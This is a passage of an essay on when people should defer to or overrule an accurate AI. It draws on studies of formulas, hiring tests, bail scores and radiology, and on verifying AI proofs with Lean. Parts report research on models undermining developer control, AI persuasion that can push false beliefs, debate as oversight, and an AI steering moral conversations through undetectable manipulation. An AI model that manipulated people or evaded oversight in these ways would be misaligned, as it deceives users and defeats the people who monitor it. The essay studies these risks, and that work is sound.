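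Apollo Research has the broadest questions about hidden aims. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control over them, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

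Several critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

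Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement doesn't meet the pledge of employee-level access. He also quotes Apollo's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

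## Do people judge better when they overrule an accurate system?

Someone who accepts that an AI is usually right may still want to overrule it sometimes. The earlier arithmetic showed that this helps only people who can recognise the questions on which they are more reliable than the AI. People have worked for decades alongside formulas, test scores and computer programs that are right more often than they are, so researchers can check how well people choose when to overrule them.

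### Formulas and experts

Some of the oldest evidence comes from clinical psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an overall impression, while statistical prediction puts the facts into a formula. The formula might add two points for each previous conviction and subtract one for a steady job.

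Only about 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. By 1996 there were 136, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

Four years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they performed about equally well, which still favours the formula in practice because it costs less than an expert's time.

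Reviews of this research suggest that experts do worse than formulas because of how they combine information, rather than how they gather it. A psychologist may be the only person who notices that a patient never mentions his brother, and someone could add that observation to a formula. But if she weighs 20 such observations in her head, she will probably weigh them differently from one day to the next, while a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time.

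### Broken legs

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula that has usually been right about a certain professor predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. You should overrule the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs and a broken leg nearly always keeps people at home. Lange had this case in mind when he made an exception for reasons that an AI has not considered.

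A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Most of the facts people use to overrule a formula are much weaker evidence. If the professor looked tired or said he was behind with his marking, he may well go to the cinema anyway.

The more accurate the formula, the stronger the fact needed to justify overruling it. Suppose a formula answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If you overruled it on ten questions chosen at random, you would on average spoil eight right answers and correct two wrong ones. To break even, you need to pick questions on which it is wrong half the time. The fact that prompts you to step in must therefore turn up at least four times as often when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For a system that is right 95% of the time, it must turn up at least 19 times as often, and for one that is right 99.9% of the time, 999 times. A broken leg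 might justify overruling even the most accurate of these systems, but a bad feeling about a job applicant is probably too weak to justify overruling any of them.

People tend to see exceptions to a system's score where there are none, partly because a fact about the person in front of them is more vivid than a score. The score may also have taken that fact into account. A judge who reads that a defendant has six previous arrests, and jails him despite a low risk score, may be counting those arrests twice.

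People who overrule a system also tend not to find out when they were wrong to do so. A manager who turns down an applicant whom the formula recommended never learns how she would have done in the job. If the manager follows the formula and the new worker leaves within a month, everyone can see that the formula was wrong. Over the years, the manager sees many of the formula's errors and few of their own.

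### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants. The work was simple and repetitive, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid to train new workers for the first several weeks, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay.

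Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and what they would do in various situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate the most promising applicants green, the middling ones yellow and the rest red. Managers saw the ratings and could hire whomever they liked.

Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare the two groups while allowing for differences between places and periods.

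The researchers then looked at 445 managers who had made about 91,000 hires with the test available. They counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. To compare managers who faced different applicants, they divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible. For example, suppose a manager with two vacancies has five green and five yellow applicants, and hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over the four remaining greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so this manager's exception rate is 40%. The average rate was 22%.

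Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. They should have hired better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Exceptions also removed much of the test's benefit. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

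Hoffman and colleagues could also track some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, because firms sometimes hired them a month or more later. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference small enough to be chance. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer.

A manager might reasonably choose someone who will leave early but work fast in the meantime. The researchers had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. A more serious problem is that the records show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. But the result also held when the researchers looked only at cases with at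 least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely.

The study shows that managers who made many exceptions did worse, not that every exception was a mistake. It also can't distinguish bad judgement from other motives, such as a manager's preference for people who share his hobbies. The jobs were unusually uniform, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on scientific grants in which reviewers' opinions added useful information beyond the applicants' publication records and other figures.

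### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. By law, judges there were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

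The city gave the judges a risk score for each defendant, based on facts such as the number of previous arrests and age at first arrest. The score recommended jail for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them get into trouble, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same rate of release. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. But she had kept some of those people in jail, where they had no chance to miss a court date. The court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score,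 and the researchers used those judges' results to estimate how all low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released.

By this measure, overruling the score raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their exceptions at random.

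The successful judges overruled the score no less often than the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had the same range of ages, politics and experience, though far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the score left out. To test this, the researchers built a formula that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts in the score. The successful judges did better than the formula's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered must have helped, while the others did worse than its imitation of them because their extra considerations were mostly noise.

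The researchers could identify some of that noise. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime. When asked what they considered in setting bail, they gave more importance to characteristics such as race than the successful judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

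Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges prevented misconduct, but some judges may have had other aims. The results were similar, though, when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crimes, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend on where the police look.

The researchers could estimate how many judges beat the score, but their figures for individual judges were generally too uncertain to show reliably which ones did. A judge who reads the study therefore usually can't tell from it whether she is in the top 10%. Each judge had decided about 600 cases on average, which is much more evidence than most people have when they think they know when to overrule an AI.

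Doctors, too, make some bad exceptions and some that may be good. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from official guidelines had no measurable justification. They also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

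A person can use an AI's estimate to adjust their own, rather than simply following or overruling it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in a study of 227 professional radiologists, who diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans.

The radiologists read some chest X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimates of the probability that the patient had various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not have. The researchers compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

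By that standard, the AI working alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked. They did take the AI into account, as their estimates moved towards its own. Its help made them more accurate when it was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

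More information should never make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the AI's estimate with their own badly. Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors that fit the results. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the two estimates as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

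Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance of the condition at 60%. The AI also gives 60%, based on the same shadow. A 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2, which is 13.5 times the starting odds of 1 to 9. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will multiply her own odds by 13.5 and become about 95% sure. She should stay at 60%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow. Even if she distrusts the AI and multiplies by only the square root of 13.5, she will end up about 85% sure. So someone can give an AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards its estimate in a particular case.

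According to the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight would by itself only waste some of its help, and the harm comes from double counting. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most patients would do best with a diagnosis from either the AI alone or a radiologist who has not seen its estimate.

The AI in this experiment was an algorithm published in 2019, so the result is better evidence about how people combine opinions than about what current systems can do. The researchers also point out that agreeing with five specialists isn't the same as being right.

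The pattern extends beyond radiology. In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on many kinds of task, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The AI may still have helped the people. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time with an AI has gained a great deal, even if the AI alone would have been right 95% of the time.

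The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar now recommend dividing the work between radiologists and AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Their recommendation adds little independent support because it comes from a commentary, not a new trial, and Rajpurkar also co-authored the paper on the 227-radiologist experiment.

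### Following wrong advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. A driver who follows a satellite navigation system down a flight of steps is an extreme example.

The bail judges showed signs of following recommendations simply because they were recommendations. At the score where the advice changed from release to jail, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points, although defendants just above and just below that score posed similar risks. The same judges rejected more than half of all recommendations to jail.

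Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, advice to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may be blamed less if the algorithm had recommended the release. A judge may therefore follow advice without being any more convinced that it is right. Yudkowsky's listener has no such protection, because people are unlikely to excuse him for believing in tails on a machine's advice.

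Telling sensible reliance from automation bias requires measuring both how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose Anna and Ben are each right 70% of the time on their own and receive yes-or-no answers from an AI. Anna accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while Ben accepts 85% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often each would be right.

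| Accuracy of the AI | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% |

Ben is much better than Anna at telling good advice from bad, but with a very accurate AI he does worse than she does, because he rejects so many of its correct answers. Anna would do well with such an AI for years and could easily conclude that she was using it wisely. On a subject where it was right only 60% of the time, though, she would do worse than she does on her own. Whatever the AI's overall accuracy, she is right on only 20% of the questions it gets wrong. Experience with a reliable AI on ordinary questions can therefore encourage a habit of accepting its answers, which would be most dangerous when an answer is strange and false.

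### Why people distrust some systems and trust others

Psychologists have found evidence of two opposing tendencies. In *algorithm aversion*, people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it makes fewer than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described this effect in 2015, and Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' neglect of the AI to it. In *algorithm appreciation*, people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than another person.

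The two findings are compatible because they come from different situations. People tend to show aversion when they have watched the algorithm fail, or when following it means giving up an opinion of their own, which experts are especially likely to have. They tend to show appreciation when they have seen no failures and are choosing between an algorithm's advice and a stranger's. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is usually in the second situation, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to suspect an error.

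Yudkowsky's builder has seen his AI fail twice and has a very firm opinion about tails, so he would probably reject its report too readily. But he has also spent years building it and has a couple of hundred reasons to admire it, so he might instead accept the report too readily. Neither bias has anything to do with whether the report is true. He could guard against both by writing down, before he asks the AI anything, what sort of claim he would accept from it and on what evidence.

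### Losing the ability to check

People who always defer to an AI get little practice at judging for themselves. Airline pilots rely on the autopilot for most of a flight, and airlines have them practise flying by hand in case it fails. Lange hoped that weighing an AI's verdicts would keep human experts in practice, but the radiologists' results suggest that people often weigh them badly.

Dividing the work also has a drawback. If an AI handles the easy X-rays alone, a young radiologist will see fewer of them, and she may need that experience to recognise the unusual ones. A hospital could have her read some of the AI's cases for training, without affecting the patients' treatment.

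Somebody who looks at the AI's answer before forming an opinion can't tell afterwards how often they would have been right without it, so they can't find out whether they do better by overruling it. One remedy is to write down an answer first, then look at the AI's, and later score both. Agarwal and colleagues collected the radiologists' opinions in this order in part of their experiment. A person who did the same for a few hundred questions would learn roughly how accurate they are when they disagree with the AI, though the bail judges' results suggest that detecting a small advantage might take many more.

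### When everyone would make the same mistake

All these studies depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Researchers can check whether a worker left or a defendant turned up in court, but for the X-rays they relied on the opinions of five specialists. If all radiologists shared a blind spot for some kind of tumour, an AI that detected it would have been marked wrong, and a radiologist who overruled it would have been marked right. A study of people overruling an AI about tails would have the same defect.

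The hiring tests and risk scores in these studies also gave ordinary answers, none of which would have seemed absurd to the people using them. That 90% of judges do worse than a risk score is evidence that people are bad at picking exceptions among routine cases, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to reject an absurd claim. A system with an excellent record may still be wrong about most of its strangest claims.

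Seeing people without tails is also not a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because the AI has already accounted for it. A crack in the AI's camera might be a broken leg if the builder discovered it only after the report.

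## Can a surprising claim be checked without trusting the AI?

A builder who can test the AI's claim by some other means doesn't need to know whether the AI is sound. Similarly, if a stranger tells you there is a leak under your sink, you can look for yourself without knowing whether the stranger is reliable.

Some claims are much easier to check without trusting the AI than others. If the AI says that the mathematics of infinity contains a contradiction, it can write out the proof, and a program can check every step. If it says that humans have tails, those are physical objects that instruments can detect. But if it says that eating meat is a grave wrong, no program or instrument will settle the matter, and the listener can only evaluate the arguments.

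### Weighing a tail

A useful test for tails would produce evidence that people can read without seeing a tail. Suppose the builder shines a beam of light just behind each of ten stools, and a counter adds one whenever something breaks a beam. When ten people sit down, the counter should reach ten if they have tails and stay at zero if they don't.

An obvious objection is that a builder with a defect like the stroke patient's might also misread the counter, seeing a ten as a zero, or decide that it was broken.

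One of Yudkowsky's readers found a way to check for a claim that a blind spot might be hiding. Somebody had posted a numbered list of strange claims with the fourth left blank, and others joked that it wasn't blank. The reader pasted the list into a program that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, on the theory that a blind spot for the claim wouldn't also hide the scrambled version. The reader resolved to report any gibberish beside number four before trying to decode it, so as not to explain it away afterwards, but found none.

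Similarly, the builder could have an assistant mix the readings from people with readings from dogs and empty stools, and label them with random letters. Before learning which letters stand for people, the builder would write down what he will conclude from each possible result. He would then miss the tails only if his blind spot distorted how he sees numbers he can't yet connect to people, or made him reject the conclusion he had committed to in writing.

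The AI could also make a prediction that doesn't mention tails. If ordinary trousers squash a hidden tail all day, people who wear looser ones might take less time off work with back pain. A clerk could check this by counting sick days, without noticing a tail. But looser trousers might help for some other reason, so this result would support the AI's claim less than a count of broken beams would.

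A defender of the claim can say that the blind spot also covers the counter, the code and the clerk, but your credence in the claim still falls with each test that finds no tails. Suppose that nine tenths of your small credence in tails comes from blind spots that wouldn't affect the counter, and one tenth from broader ones that would hide its reading. If you see a zero, only the broader ones remain, and your credence falls to about a tenth of what it was. If each further test also finds no tails and rules out nine tenths of the remaining possibilities, six tests in all will cut your credence to about a millionth of what it was at the start.

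It would also be odd for a defect to let people hear and understand the sentence "humans have tails" but hide every number that supported it. An AI that understands the defect well enough to describe it should usually be able to design a test that avoids it. If the AI says no such test is possible, that counts somewhat against its claim.

### What a proof checker guarantees

One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested giving the contradiction about infinity to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians now often use one called Lean. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as computer code. Lean expands the code into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program at its centre, the kernel, checks each of them. The check doesn't depend on how the person or AI found the proof.

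Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that having one computer check another's work may seem circular, but the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, applies fixed rules, while a language model learns from examples. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

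Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but its code defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The proof is then trivial, since any such number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, even though it shows nothing about actual primes. A subtler mistake can come from division, because Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero for convenience, and an author who forgets this may state something other than what they meant.

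Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can often check them even when the proof is too long to read.

### The mathematical claims of 2026

Several AI-written proofs in 2026 used this method. The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

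On 8 September OpenAI announced that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations could break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found the answer about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

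The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but they learned little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

The Lean proof also differs from the paper in places, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one place, the paper claims to control the size of a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

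Bastounis and colleagues also give a simple example of how this can happen. Someone wants to prove that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, but their proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is −1 when *x* is 0. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to put this faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who knew only that the translation had passed might have thought the original proof was sound.

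Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So people can believe the theorem without trusting the AI, but they can't yet believe every step of the paper on the same grounds. An AI that is right about a strange fact might also explain it incorrectly.

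On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, presenting the results it considered significant from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of results, some with Lean proofs. An advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

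OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be much higher, because few people can have read many of the manuscripts so quickly.

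Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills equations used in particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page written proof private but let five outside physicists examine the work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that by 10 November they had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem and said they were satisfied, although they did not "claim to fully understand" the written proof. A human has to check that the code addresses the right problem, but the physicists could do this without following the argument.

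The most thorough check followed on 21 November. The day before, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for "full confidence" in it:

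- The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people ran the code, and it produced the same proof file each time.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. But a proof that a checker is sound still has to take something on trust, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

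No person understands the whole proof. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, but Maynard said he was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force. The claim depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Readers had much better reason to believe the result about primes, even though Alpöge was an author of both.

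### A contradiction about infinity

Yudkowsky's claim about infinity would be easier to check than any of these. The statement to be proved would just be "false", Lean's way of expressing a contradiction, so nobody could dispute what it meant. If Lean's kernel and several independent checkers all accepted a proof of "false" from Lean's standard rules, the builder would know that those rules were inconsistent. Lean's rules are somewhat stronger than ordinary set theory, so the AI would still have to show that the contradiction didn't come from the extra strength.

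Mathematicians can't follow 17 million lines of proof about prime numbers, but they accept them because of the checkers' results. They could accept a proof of a contradiction the same way, even if, as Yudkowsky supposed, they couldn't see the contradiction when they read the proof. A blind spot would prevent this only if it also kept them from seeing the checkers' results.

Such a result would also discredit every other proof in Lean, including the one about the Riemann Hypothesis. Inconsistent rules allow a proof of any statement, so a checker's approval would mean nothing until mathematicians repaired the rules.

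If the AI insists that the contradictions are obvious but can't produce one that passes, the builder has good reason to doubt it, because an obvious contradiction should not be hard for the AI to write down.

### Arguments as evidence

Most surprising claims come with neither a proof nor a test, and the AI will offer arguments instead. Ordinary arguments leave gaps, which listeners fill with their own sense of what is plausible, and a skilful speaker can exploit this. Following an argument is therefore a weaker check than checking a proof, though the two can feel the same.

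In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and others found that methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Persuasive AI can also lead people towards the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they each believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In follow-up experiments, the AI lost most of its effect when it couldn't use facts and evidence, but it worked about as well when people thought they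 were talking to a human.

This suggests that the participants were responding to evidence rather than to a machine's authority. But when the researchers later told another model, GPT-4o, to argue for conspiracy theories, it raised people's belief in them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. It became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. People therefore can't assume they have moved towards the truth just because an AI changed their minds.

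Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the same difficulty from the listener's side in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He found unorthodox books about ancient history completely convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that on subjects where he could be argued into anything, he should sometimes ignore an argument even if he couldn't refute it. He acknowledged that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously, or nobody would ever correct the accepted view.

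By Bayes' rule, a convincing argument from an AI is weaker evidence the better the AI is at defending false claims. Suppose an ordinary speaker can find a convincing argument for half of true claims and 5% of false ones. Hearing one then multiplies the odds on the claim by ten. If an AI can find one for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, hearing it multiplies the odds by only 1.125. A claim with a prior probability of one in 1,000 would rise to about one in 100 after the ordinary speaker's argument, but only to about one in 890 after the AI's.

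The stroke patient could misuse Alexander's rule against her doctor. She can't answer his argument, but she could dismiss it by saying that clever people can argue for anything. The rule is safest if it applies only to an argument's persuasive force, not to facts the listener can check. If the AI argues that humans have tails because a certain bone in an anatomical collection has an unusual shape, the listener can ask to see the bone.

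### Two AIs before one judge

Another way to use arguments is to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so the honest side would tend to win.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Without help, judges that were weaker language models chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time, and human judges did so 60% of the time. After a debate, the models were right 76% of the time and the people 88%. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations were really in the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on without trusting the debaters.

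The benefit of debate depends on the task. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested it on a wider range of questions, also in 2024, it consistently worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. Judges also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had read something the judges hadn't, but the results were mixed when both had the same information.

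A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues comes closer to Yudkowsky's case, because its judges already had opinions. They assessed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall over the single adviser. People with mainstream views gained 15.2%, while sceptics, who were more often wrong at the start, gained only 4.7%. If this pattern is general, debate gives the least help to the judges who most need correcting, and a judge with a blind spot about tails might gain nothing.

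Debates can also fail even when the judge is unbiased. Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which the honest debater knows something is wrong but can't find the mistake because the argument has so many steps. Two AIs with similar training may share a fault, so that neither points it out.

### Moral claims

There is no agreed list of correct moral answers to score an AI against. Sarah McGrath thinks this helps to explain why moral deference seems odd. If a friend tells you that a restaurant has closed, you can just believe it. But it would be strange to say that you believe eating meat is wrong because a friend told you, and that you have no idea why it is wrong. You can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but checking a moral expert seems to require the same judgement that you want the expert to replace.

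Alison Hills objects to moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. She accepts that deferring might give you moral knowledge, but argues that it wouldn't give you moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right and being able to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who helps a neighbour only because an AI said it was right does a good thing, but not for the reasons that make it good. On this view, a person should have the AI explain the reasons and then decide for themselves.

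David Enoch replies that other people may suffer while you work on your understanding. He imagines a man who supported several of his country's wars and later decided that each was unjust, while a friend opposed them from the start. When the next war comes, the man has good reason to think his friend is more likely to be right. If he ignores the friend to reach his own view, he raises his risk of supporting a serious injustice.

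Paulina Sliwa adds that people often ask for moral advice and see nothing strange in it. Someone who is angry with a colleague may ask a friend whether the anger is fair, because the friend is less likely to be biased. Sliwa thinks the odd-sounding examples mislead because they involve famous controversies, where it is hard to tell who the experts are.

Enoch's example also suggests a way to score a moral adviser. The man compares his friend's opinions with the ones he reaches later, once he knows more and has calmed down. The builder could score an AI this way by recording its moral advice and comparing it with his own opinions several years later. But this works only if the AI hasn't shaped those later opinions. If they talk every day in the meantime, the AI may persuade him to agree with it, which would raise its score whether or not it was right.

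Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy since the 1990s, raised a similar worry in a discussion with Christiano. He imagined an AI that holds what looks like a normal conversation about ethics but chooses every remark to lead the other person to a particular conclusion. It might never say anything that can be checked and found false. Its errors would be philosophical, and people don't know in general which ways of reasoning about philosophy lead to the truth. An AI assistant used as a filter might not recognise the errors either.

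Christiano argued that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose the manipulator thinks of ten natural replies and always sends the one that most favours its conclusion. An equally capable assistant could work out the same ten and notice the pattern. A sincere friend picking among the ten at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the most favourable choice three times in a row.

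But a sincere friend also chooses remarks deliberately, and if the conclusion is correct, honest conversation will keep leading towards it too. Christiano acknowledged that the assistant might be unable to tell whether a series of remarks was suspiciously slanted towards a conclusion or just gave good reasons for it. Dai also pointed out that a filter which flags unexpected changes of mind would discourage real ones. Moral progress would then depend on which changes the filters had learned to classify as normal.

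The two agreed on more than this suggests, because Christiano hoped people could put off the hardest moral questions until they could discuss them more safely. A listener can put off judging many of an AI's moral claims, but not when the decision is urgent, as it is for Enoch's voter.

### Judging the work or the worker

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to rely on an AI's work. People can evaluate the output, as they do when they check a proof with Lean. Or they can evaluate the process that produced it, for example by auditing the AI's motives and testing its abilities. If they can evaluate the output well enough, they can use work from an AI they don't trust.

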